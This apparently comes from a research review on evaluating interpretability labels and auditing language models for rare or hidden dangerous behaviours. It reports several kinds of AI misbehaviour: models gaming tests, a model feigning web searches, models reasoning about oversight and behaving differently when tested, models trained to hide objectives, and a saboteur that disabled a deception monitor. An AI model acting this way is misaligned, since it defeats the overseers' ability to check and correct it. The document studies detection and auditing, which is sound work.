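In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) asked how well a program could do on these tests without seeing the label. Chen used Neuronpedia's stored results from fuzzing, the test with marked tokens, for 500 GPT-2 features. The software that prepares the test marks only the strongly active tokens in active passages. In each inactive passage, it marks as many tokens as were active, even weakly, in the average active passage. As a result, active passages averaged 1.9 marks and inactive ones 3.6.

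A program given the number of marks in the inactive passages, which then only counted marks, was 96.9% accurate, compared with 83.8% for language models that read the labels. On another 500 features, a similar counting rule that was not given the number in advance was 90.2% accurate, compared with 84.4% for the language models. Both comparisons give active and inactive passages equal weight.

However, the language models don't seem to have been counting marks. When Chen gave both kinds of passage the same pattern of marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.1 percentage points. Chen also shuffled the labels between features in a simulation test on ordinary web text. The correlation between predicted and actual activity fell from 0.33 to 0.01 for Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, and from 0.19 to 0.02 for Llama 3.1 8B. So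 scorers do use the labels, but a score of 84% is less impressive when a program can get 97% without them.

Chen proposes a minimum standard. Let $S_0$ be the best score that any of a chosen set of label-blind rules achieves on the same passages. The score for a label *e* counts as evidence about that label only if

$$\text{score}(e) > S_0 \geq \text{score}(\tilde e)$$

where $\tilde e$ is a label taken from another feature. None of the stored fuzzing results meets this standard on average.

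This is a problem for absolute scores, but it is less clear whether it is one for rankings. In a check using Jev's scores for 49 features, Chen found no evidence that flaws in the test passages had changed which features ranked highest. But the check was weak. When Chen deliberately added such a flaw to about half of the features, the check missed it in all 200 trials.

A score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing, as Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. He ran a standard detection test five times on the same SAE with different random choices, and the scores averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of only 0.004. For some other SAE benchmarks, he could check whether the score measured the right thing by using artificial data with known features. He couldn't do this for the detection test because those features have no meaning in words,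 so there was nothing for a label to describe. The detection score also couldn't reliably distinguish four similar versions of one SAE design, because differences between training runs and between stages of training obscured the differences between versions.

Scores for single features are less reliable than averages. When van der Ben and colleagues reworded labels without changing their meaning, stable differences between features accounted for 82% to 93% of the variation in detection scores, but only 24% to 27% of the variation in fuzzing scores, so a feature's fuzzing score depended heavily on phrasing. Although fuzzing had agreed best with people's ratings when Paulo and colleagues compared the methods, detection is probably the better guide for choosing between two labels for one feature.

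### Features from random networks

A label's high score can be justified even if the label reveals nothing about what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models after replacing the models' weights with random numbers. In the strictest version, they replaced every weight, so the model contained no learned information about language. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled and scored 100 features from each SAE.

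In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest, with 70 million, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. The researchers also fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, and the labels for those features scored close to chance, so the test is unlikely to give high scores to everything.

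The labels for the random networks were often true. One feature was active on "trainers", another on "small" and another on "tasks". Even a random network produces similar activations each time the same word appears, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word, and a label naming the word will predict the feature's activity almost perfectly.

People made this point in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of the result. They also cited a control experiment that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. The experiment also produced many single-word features, but the researchers couldn't make sense of most of the others. The researchers concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

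Heap and colleagues found something similar by measuring how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the activity that falls on token *t*, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature active only on "small" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from early to late layers in the trained models but stayed low in the random models. Only the trained model had features that were both widely spread and well explained by their labels. The average score does not show this difference, but a researcher could show it by reporting scores separately for high-entropy features.

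In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features from each SAE, then used each label to tell 50 passages that activated the feature from 50 that didn't. It was right 90% of the time with an ordinary SAE for Gemma 2, and 88% with an SAE whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting points.

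That second SAE was less random than it sounds. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which allows each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees and so have a component of up to 0.6 along something it has learned. By comparison, two unrelated directions in Gemma 2's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. The encoder, which decides when each feature is active, was also free to train. The 88% is therefore better evidence of how much an SAE can learn despite this restriction than of how easy random features are to label.

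Another of their baselines is a better test of labels. They fixed the encoder's directions at random and trained only the decoder and the threshold at which each feature becomes active. About 30% of these features had labels that were right more than 70% of the time. This fits with the BERT study, where people found patterns in random directions about as often as in neurons. So reasonable labels are fairly common even when chance determines what a feature responds to, though much less common than the 88% figure suggests.

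Neither group concludes that SAEs are useless. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and Heap and colleagues say that trained models may well contain meaningful features that average scores do not reveal.

Trained features are easier to distinguish from random ones by testing their effects than by testing their activity. Paulo and colleagues built an SAE from 131,072 random directions and measured how well labels described the effect of strengthening each feature. Scores for a trained SAE rose in later layers, but the random SAE's effects remained uninterpretable even in those layers. A researcher who wants to claim that a feature affects the model's behaviour should therefore test its effect and compare the result with a random baseline.

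### When the explainer and scorer share mistakes

In many of these studies, the same model wrote the labels and scored them. Kim and colleagues, who used Llama for both jobs, acknowledge that a model may favour its own labels. They argue that their tests reduce this risk because the scorer predicts when a feature is active and doesn't rate the quality of the label. This is a good defence against simple favouritism, since the feature's real activity doesn't depend on how Llama would rate the label.

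This test is less good at catching errors that come from shared habits of language. For example, a model might label a feature "short substrings" when it is active on tokens ending in "u", and a second copy might associate those words with the same tokens. The label would score well but mislead any person who read it. Both copies may also miss the same kind of pattern. If neither detects patterns in spelling, the feature will get a low score and appear to have no clear meaning.

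Kim and colleagues also collected labels from GPT and Gemini models and measured how much the three explainers agreed. Disagreement is a useful warning that a label may be wrong, but all three could still make the same mistake.

A stricter approach is to have different models test each other's labels. Delisle and Tan did this in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026). They argue that SAEs for many models waste features on a single direction that dominates the activations, and they tried removing that direction before training the SAE. They compared ordinary and modified SAEs on eight models, taking the 100 features from each SAE whose removal most damaged the model's predictions. Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small each wrote labels, which the other tested.

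The score is the probability that the scorer rates a random active passage as more likely to be active than a random inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5. The researchers tested each label against random inactive passages and against inactive passages where a feature with a similar direction was active. The table shows how much the modification changed the score for five of the eight models.

| Model studied | Qwen writes, random passages | Mistral writes, random passages | Qwen writes, similar feature active | Mistral writes, similar feature active |
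|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | +0.26 | +0.05 | +0.22 | −0.01 |
| Pythia-1.4B | +0.18 | +0.07 | +0.15 | +0.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.20 | +0.11 | +0.12 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

With random passages, the two arrangements agreed for all eight models on whether the modification helped, but not on how much. The improvement was five times as large on GPT-2 when Qwen wrote the labels, and roughly twice as large on four other models. With the harder passages, the improvement on GPT-2 disappeared when Mistral wrote the labels. A study using only Qwen as explainer would have reported a large benefit for GPT-2 under both tests.

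The researchers had the two models swap labelling and scoring roles, so their results can't show whether the difference comes from the labels or the scoring. Neither model scored its own labels, which avoids self-preference but leaves the size of that bias unknown. Running all four combinations of labeller and scorer would answer both questions for about twice the cost.

van der Ben and colleagues isolated the effect of the explainer by keeping Gemini Flash as the scorer and replacing it with GPT-4o mini as the explainer. Stable differences between features accounted for 75% of the variation in detection scores on one model and 85% on the other. Detection scores were therefore fairly consistent overall, but the two explainers still disagreed substantially about which features were the most interpretable. Both sets of scores also came from Gemini Flash, so any mistakes it makes as a scorer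 could affect both.

### Searching with labels and ruling behaviours out

Machine-written labels are good enough for searching a dictionary if someone checks the results. If a label is wrong, a reviewer wastes a few minutes on an irrelevant feature. When Jiang and colleagues compared Grok-4 with other models, for example, a judge checked every difference that the labels suggested.

In Delisle and Tan's study, labels for 100 randomly chosen features from each ordinary SAE averaged between 0.70 and 0.83 against random inactive passages. The averages fell to between 0.64 and 0.71 when a similar feature was active in the inactive passages. Labels are much better at leading a search to the right area of a dictionary than to the right feature, so a reviewer who finds a promising label should look at similar features too.

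A search by label can also miss relevant features. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) examined language models as they graded summaries, and selected internal features whose activity differed between good and bad summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had labelled these features from their strongest examples. Only a few of the labels concerned anything like writing quality, and 36% had no evident connection to evaluating text. Many mentioned numbers or code. The labels may describe the strongest examples accurately, and some of the features may be related to quality only indirectly, but someone who searched the labels for "quality" would have found very few of these features.

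Missing some features matters much more if the aim is to show that a behaviour is absent. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's check, nine of the 50 labels were false or didn't mention that the feature was mainly about the output. Suppose 18% of labels have one of these faults, independently of each other. If ten features relate to one dangerous behaviour, at least one will almost certainly have an adequate label, and a search has a good chance of finding it. But if ten dangerous behaviours have one feature each, the chance that all ten labels are adequate is 0.82¹⁰, or about 14%.

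The 18% is a rough figure from one small model, and similar features may well have similar faults, which would make the search less reliable too. A team could try to improve its odds by having people rewrite low-scoring labels, but that wouldn't have helped with the feature that anticipates a word related to applications, because Delphi's label scored 85.5% on detection even though it described only the input. The expert's label, which explained what the feature does, scored 55%.

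## Whether rare dangerous behaviours are missed

Even ten adequate labels for ten dangerous behaviours would help only if each behaviour had a feature in the dictionary and someone read its label. Neither is certain for a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. An unsupervised search can reveal such a behaviour only if four conditions hold:

1. **Presence:** the behaviour, or the internal activity behind it, occurs in the text, prompts or transcripts that the search covers.
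2. **Candidate:** the method returns a candidate that corresponds to the behaviour.
3. **Reading:** triage passes that candidate to a reviewer.
4. **Recognition:** the reviewer understands what the candidate shows and sees that it is dangerous.

The chance of discovery is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

$$P(\text{found}) = P(\text{present}) \cdot P(\text{candidate}\mid\text{present}) \cdot P(\text{read}\mid\text{candidate}) \cdot P(\text{recognised}\mid\text{read})$$

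Suppose, with invented numbers, that these probabilities are 0.5, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.7. Their product, which can never exceed the smallest of them, is 0.042, so the search would miss the behaviour about 96% of the time, even though three of the four steps work at least half the time. Perfect recognition would raise the chance of discovery only to 6%, while reading every candidate would raise it to 21%.

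In this example, the behaviour has only one candidate. If it had five, each with an independent 14% chance (0.2 × 0.7) of reaching a reviewer who recognised it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 53%, and the overall chance would rise to about 16%. Duplicates therefore make a dangerous behaviour harder to miss, although duplicates of harmless candidates waste reading time.

### Presence

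If each conversation independently shows a behaviour with probability *p*, the chance that one conversation doesn't show it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of *n* conversations does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one sighting is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including it. A 95% chance requires about 300,000 conversations, because the required sample is roughly 3/*p* when the behaviour's frequency, *p*, is small.

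A behaviour that appears only once in 300,000 sampled conversations may still go unnoticed. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe an audit at OpenAI that allows for this. They take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have a new model write the next reply. An automated audit then looks for new kinds of misbehaviour. They point out that coverage with this method depends on both sampling enough conversations and having an audit sensitive enough to find the misbehaviour in them.

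Before examining real conversations with GPT-5.4, researchers predicted that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur at a rate of 0.00286% (about one in 35,000) or more. They derived this threshold by assuming that the audit would find any type with at least ten examples among roughly 700,000 conversations. They also wanted at most a 0.5% chance that a type at the threshold would have fewer than ten examples. A type expected to occur 20 times meets that requirement, and 20 in 700,000 is 0.00286%. The audit found no new type.

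This result depends heavily on the assumption that ten examples are always enough. The evidence for it comes from a behaviour called calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers later applied the audit to simulated conversations and found that it would have revealed this behaviour before release. They call this evidence limited because it comes from one fairly common behaviour. Ten conversations in which a model subtly manipulates someone could be much harder to notice.

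More conversations also won't help much if the simulation suppresses the behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the rate in real use was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors, including this one, to differences between the simulated and real environments. In a sample of 10,000 replies, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once would be 97% at the real rate but only 16% at the simulated rate. The main study also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so behaviours that occur only in those settings could not have appeared in its data.

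The choice of text can matter more than the amount. Williams and colleagues used a monitor to look for "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how people are overseeing it, and found it in 0.12% of GPT-5.2's real conversations but in 62% and 76% of its transcripts from two groups of alignment tests. Someone searching for the internal activity behind metagaming would therefore find hundreds of times as many examples in the test transcripts as in the same number of real conversations.

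Test transcripts may lack some behaviours that occur in real use. When asked to distinguish tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every kind of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves well whenever it classifies a conversation as a test, even a very large collection of test transcripts might contain no examples of how it behaves in other conversations.

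Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of it appearing is about 10%. Yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that alignment training makes undesirable responses rarer. Partly successful safety training can therefore make the remaining problems harder to find.

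### Forecasting from small samples

Researchers can sometimes estimate the risk of a behaviour that hasn't appeared in their sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model may refuse a request 999 times and comply once. They call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. If query *i* has probability $p_i$ and users send each of *n* queries once, the chance of at least one bad reply is

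$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

This is the sampling formula again, but with a different probability for each query. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the researchers forecast how high those probabilities will be in a larger set. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one query in *n* exceeds. For large *n*, they found that it often approximately follows

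$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where *C* and *k* are constants that they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the sample. In an invented example, the best query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the best in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase, the best query in 10,000 should work about once in 460 attempts, and the best in 100,000 about once in 60. A developer who had tested only 1,000 queries could then expect trouble without having seen any.

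Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less work than sampling and judging whole replies.

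A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is useful when the alternative is no estimate. But ten unusual queries can distort it, and the method assumes that future queries will resemble those in the sample. The researchers tested forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in queries, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase.

Later work estimates small probabilities more directly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the likeliest next token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, the model gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them.

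The judge's mistakes could inflate that figure. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to produce a harmful reply even if the model had never given one. But the same judge found harmful replies from another model, Olmo 3 7B, to only 17.9% of the requests. Unless Llama's refusals are much easier to misread than Olmo's, false alarms probably explain only a small part of Llama's 74.0%.

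Sampling 10,000 replies per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues also steered the models towards harmful replies and corrected for the steering. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a reply *x* in the original model and $q(x)$ its probability in the steered one. If $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *k* replies is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

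If steering makes a harmful reply 200 times as likely, importance sampling counts that reply as 1/200 of a reply. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model writes extremely long or repetitive replies, without access to the model's internals. The method divides a rare event into less rare stages. For instance, a program might find the prompts that produce the longest tenth of replies, generate variations that still produce replies that long, and take the longest tenth again. If 40% of replies pass the target length after three such stages, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.4, or one in 2,500. The method can produce estimates from as few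 as 200 replies.

Eshra and colleagues build prompts from random combinations of tokens and say that their figures don't estimate rates in real use. Their method also needs a severity measure that rises gradually. Length can rise this way, but a model that misbehaves only after a secret password may behave no differently as prompts get closer to that password.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one failure doesn't show how probable it is. Rare-event estimation methods address that problem, but they need a program or judge that can identify the behaviour. They can estimate how often a model will explain how to make chlorine gas, but they won't reveal a behaviour that nobody has described.

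### From behaviour to candidate

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can fail to learn a feature for a concept that occurs in its training text. Training minimises the average error, and a feature lowers that average by roughly how often its concept occurs multiplied by how much error the feature removes each time. A feature for a concept that occurs once in a million tokens therefore has to remove 1,000 times as much error per occurrence as a feature for one that occurs once in a thousand to lower the average equally. A feature for a concept that never occurs does not lower it at all.

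Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs in their largest dictionary, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them. They suggested that a dictionary might need about a billion features to capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. At five minutes per feature, labelling that dictionary would take one person about 42,000 working years.

The same problem occurs with images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes an SAE trained on photographs of birds, very few of which had purple underparts. The SAE learned no dedicated feature for purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved for the concept showed them. A reviewer looking at those images would have had no reason to think of purple underparts.

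One solution is to change the training text. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with 9,200 tokens from physics papers and used a search program to find 13.9 million tokens of related text in a general web collection. They trained an existing SAE further on that text. This SAE learned features for many more of the rare words in physics papers than an SAE given extra training on the whole collection.

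They also changed the training objective so that it gives more weight to the passages the SAE reconstructs worst. If $L_i$ is the error on passage *i* and there are *N* passages, the tilted loss is

$$\tilde L = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,tL_i}\right)$$

If three passages have an error of 1 and a fourth has an error of 5, the ordinary average is 2, while the tilted loss is about 3.7 at *t* = 1 and approaches 5 as *t* grows. A large *t* therefore favours learning a feature for the fourth passage, even if its subject is rare. The resulting SAEs covered more rare words, and their labels predicted activity better, but their average error was slightly higher and training was more demanding.

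To see whether specialised SAEs are useful in practice, Muhamed and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from short biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier relied on gender. They then used SAE features to remove the gender information, and measured accuracy separately for male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The lowest accuracy among the four groups was 76.0% with a general SAE and 88.5% with one specialised using only five example biographies.

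Also retraining the classifier nearly eliminated the gap, at 89.0% against 89.5%. Gender is also a common concept in biographies. The test is good evidence that a specialised SAE can represent one kind of text more fully, but it tells us little about rare dangerous behaviours.

Two other studies support the general idea. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that the errors of SAEs trained on clinical text contained less structure of a simple, learnable kind than those of general SAEs. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) keeps the original SAE and trains a second one on its errors. This should suit a team with little time to read features, because the existing labels remain valid and people only have to read the new features.

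Specialisation requires examples of the chosen subject, which nobody can collect for a behaviour they haven't imagined. A team could instead choose a setting where unknown misbehaviour would be especially harmful, such as agents handling passwords, and search text from that setting without naming a behaviour. This would leave less irrelevant text to search, but the behaviour would still have to occur in the selected text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, treats training text as one of several bottlenecks, so an SAE trained on suitable text may still fail for other reasons.

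*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that features an SAE learned for other things can combine to detect a concept excluded from training, though they may cover only part of it. On one set of images, a supervised classifier using the original activations achieved an F1 score of about 0.998, while the best combinations of features from two types of SAE reached 0.897 and 0.752. The classifier had an advantage because it received more supervision. In an unsupervised search, a reviewer would also have no single feature to label for a concept spread across several.

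Methods that search transcripts have a similar weakness. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a behaviour found in very few transcripts may not form a visible cluster on Hodoscope's map. In their three tests, the cheating they were looking for made up 1.1% to 17.3% of the relevant group's actions, so none of it was rare. A behaviour that occurred once in 100,000 actions would have only a 23% chance of appearing at all in the largest group of 26,375 actions.

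If a rare dangerous behaviour did appear, Hodoscope's reading list might still include it, because the list favours actions far from those already chosen. But an action outside any distinctive patch gets only about a tenth of the maximum density weight. To rank equally with an action in the most distinctive patch, it would have to be about ten times as far from everything already on the list.

### Reading

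Triage often removes rare candidates because there is too little evidence about them. For example, an audit that used Tian and colleagues' minimum of 15 activating passages would never examine the rarest features. Collecting 20 passages for a feature active once in 10 million tokens would take about 200 million tokens.

A team could triage candidates by how harmful they seem instead of how common they are. Wang and colleagues, for example, ranked them by having a judge score steered answers for misalignment. Severity is a better guide than frequency if a single incident could be catastrophic.

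This works less well when a judge has to find a few harmful conversations among a great many harmless ones. If a fraction *p* of conversations show the behaviour, and the judge catches a share *r* of these and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{rp}{rp+f(1-p)}$$

Suppose ten of a million conversations show the behaviour, and the judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag nine harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. A reviewer who spent a minute on each would need about 167 hours. For half of the flags to be correct, the judge could wrongly flag only about nine harmless conversations in a million.

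If a second judge had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first judge's, about eight harmful conversations and 100 harmless ones would remain, and a person could check them in under two hours. But two language models may flag the same harmless conversations and miss the same harmful ones, and adding reviewers at the end would not recover the harmful conversations they missed.

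### Recognition

A reviewer can read a dangerous action and see nothing wrong. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action from a coding test in which an agent used the command "git log" to retrieve the correct solution from a program's history. When asked to look for suspicious behaviour, Claude called the command "a routine investigation step". After the researchers explained that some agents used the history to copy solutions, Claude immediately recognised the problem.

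This is one action judged by one model. Programmers often use "git log" for honest reasons, so a person who saw only that action might well have made the same mistake. The researchers also nearly gave Claude the answer in their explanation. They don't report whether Claude would then have flagged honest uses of the command too. If so, the explanation would have made it more suspicious without making it more accurate.

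Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) found in *Unknown Unknowns* that language model judges detected manipulative behaviour much less reliably when their instructions didn't name the kind of manipulation. Even METR's sweep for deception missed the agents that were faking transcript entries.

However, naming a broad category of behaviour may often be enough for a judge to catch it. In Zhong and colleagues' monitoring experiment, GPT-5.4-mini caught most of the cheating with only general instructions to look for it. It also read whole transcripts, where an agent's purpose is easier to see than in a single command. A sensible judge prompt would describe the agent's task and what counts as doing it honestly, and include as much of the transcript as possible.

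Even this requires someone to know what honest work looks like. Honest work is fairly easy to recognise in a coding test, but much harder to recognise when a model gives personal advice, as with the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

### Searches that don't depend on frequency

Steering searches avoid part of the problem because they can bring out a behaviour from a prompt that doesn't normally trigger it. The model has to be capable of the behaviour, but the behaviour doesn't have to occur in any text. This gives them an advantage over an SAE for planted backdoors and other behaviours with unusual triggers. But the size of a behaviour's effect matters more in these searches, because they reward large changes, and Mack found no vector for the swapped arithmetic operation he had planted.

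A reviewer who finds a dangerous behaviour through steering still needs to know whether the model would ever show it without steering. Once the reviewer has described the behaviour, a judge could identify it in steered replies, and the importance sampling correction used by Angell and colleagues could estimate how likely it is without steering. The estimate would apply only to the prompts tested. If the behaviour depends on an unknown trigger, its probability on ordinary prompts could be close to zero, and a low estimate would be falsely reassuring.

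A behaviour that is rare in a model's output may have a common internal cause, which is then easier to find than the behaviour itself. The "toxic persona" feature influenced many kinds of malicious answer, so someone could discover it without seeing the rarest of them. Anthropic's natural language descriptions of activations also suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested in several evaluations where it never said so.

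This is less likely to help with a narrow trigger. Suppose a model inserts a vulnerability only when a program mentions a particular company. The part of the model that recognises the company could be inactive on nearly all other text, so an SAE would be unlikely to learn a feature for it. A feature for vulnerabilities in general would probably exist, but it would also be active when the model was fixing them.

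### Rare, subtle and unfamiliar behaviours

Behaviours can escape discovery because they are rare, subtle or unfamiliar, though people often call any behaviour that is hard to find "rare". An agent that deletes a user's files once in 10 million tasks shows a rare behaviour, but anyone who saw it would recognise the problem. If a model often gives slightly worse advice to some users, the behaviour is subtle, because each answer looks normal and the difference may be too small to produce a clear candidate. The copying that Hodoscope revealed was unfamiliar as a way of cheating on that benchmark, although the git-history commands were easy to see and made up 17.3% of MiniMax-M2.5's actions.

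The table gives invented probabilities for three such behaviours.

| Behaviour | Present | Candidate | Read | Recognised | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.029 |
| Subtle | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.030 |
| Unfamiliar | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.027 |

Each of the three behaviours has about a 3% chance of discovery, but they need different remedies. Searching ten times as much text would raise the chance that the rare behaviour is present from 5% to 40%, and its chance of discovery to 23%. The other two are already in the text, so a larger search would not make them more likely to be present. The subtle behaviour needs a method that is sensitive to small effects, or one that compares many answers at once. The unfamiliar behaviour needs reviewers who understand the task well enough to ask why an agent is doing something that looks ordinary.

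A behaviour can also be hard to discover for more than one reason. If it were as rare as the first example and as subtle as the second, its chance of discovery would be 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.15%. Searching ten times as much text would raise that only to about 1.2%.

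## Tests on models with planted behaviours

When a search of a real model finds nothing, either the model has no dangerous behaviour or the method missed it. To avoid this ambiguity, researchers can train a hidden behaviour into a model, then have people or programs look for it without being given details of it. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can count misses as well as discoveries.

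### Anthropic's blind audits

Anthropic ran a test of this kind in 2025 with four human teams. The model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in reward models. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* describes the model and how Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) replicated it with Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the replica on invented documents describing 52 reward model flaws, then rewarded it for exploiting them and for hiding that it did so.

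*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of the four teams uncovered the original model's objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs were one of several techniques in that audit, and that inspecting active features helped teams identify the objective. But Anthropic had trained the SAE on the invented documents, so its training data included text describing the behaviour the teams were looking for. Auditors of a real model would rarely have such text. Four teams using several techniques are also too few to show how much the features added to what people learned by reading the model's answers.

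The test on the Llama copy shows more clearly what the program does and what people do. The researchers used an ordinary SAE, ranked its features by their total activity on prompts from the model's training data, and examined the top 20. One feature was active where the model exploited a flaw, for example by adding a country's population in parentheses, writing unnecessary decimal places or encouraging users to vote. The ranking reduced the dictionary to 20 features, but a person still had to work out what population figures and voting advice had in common.

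That is much easier with a list of the 52 flaws, which the researchers had. They say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team without the list. A machine-written label might not have helped either. In ordinary conversations with the original Llama model, the feature was mostly active on technical and scientific content, such as chemistry terms, so a label based on those conversations would probably have sounded harmless.

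A program can repeat an audit from scratch, which people can't do once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that took the same test with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of attempts and often fixated on an early hypothesis. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. If ten agents each had an independent 13% chance, at least one would be right 75% of the time, but someone would still have to recognise the right answer. Anthropic considers interpretability tools and a search of the training data key to success here. However, it developed and tested the agent on the same audit, so the agent may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

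A second Anthropic agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and found seven of ten planted behaviours. With only ten behaviours, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. The agent also left many suspicious transcripts for a person to review.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, along with scores and summary reports. The reports and average scores revealed only one saboteur, but a researcher who also read some of the highest-scoring transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours.

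The agent had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts. This evidence was lost when the agent summarised and averaged thousands of them, because all five models also misbehaved in erratic ways. Triage therefore worked when it led a person to particular transcripts, but not when an average took their place. This sabotage was also easy to recognise, and a reader might miss sabotage that resembled an ordinary mistake. For example, one saboteur was asked to repair a program that monitored models for deception, and it changed the program so that it no longer checked for deception.

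### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools on many models. It covers 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. One used 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other used 40,000 invented documents about a model that behaves this way.

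They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. One used only replies that kept the secret, while the other, KTO, also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation, the agent made ten guesses, and a judge counted it as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour.

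Three of the tools change how the agent gets text from the model. Text completion has the model continue a passage outside any conversation, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling starts its reply with chosen words. In the batch versions, another language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and the agent receives all the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
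|---|---|
| Text completion, batch version | 58.0% |
| User sampling, batch version | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, batch version | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, without batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 transcripts from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
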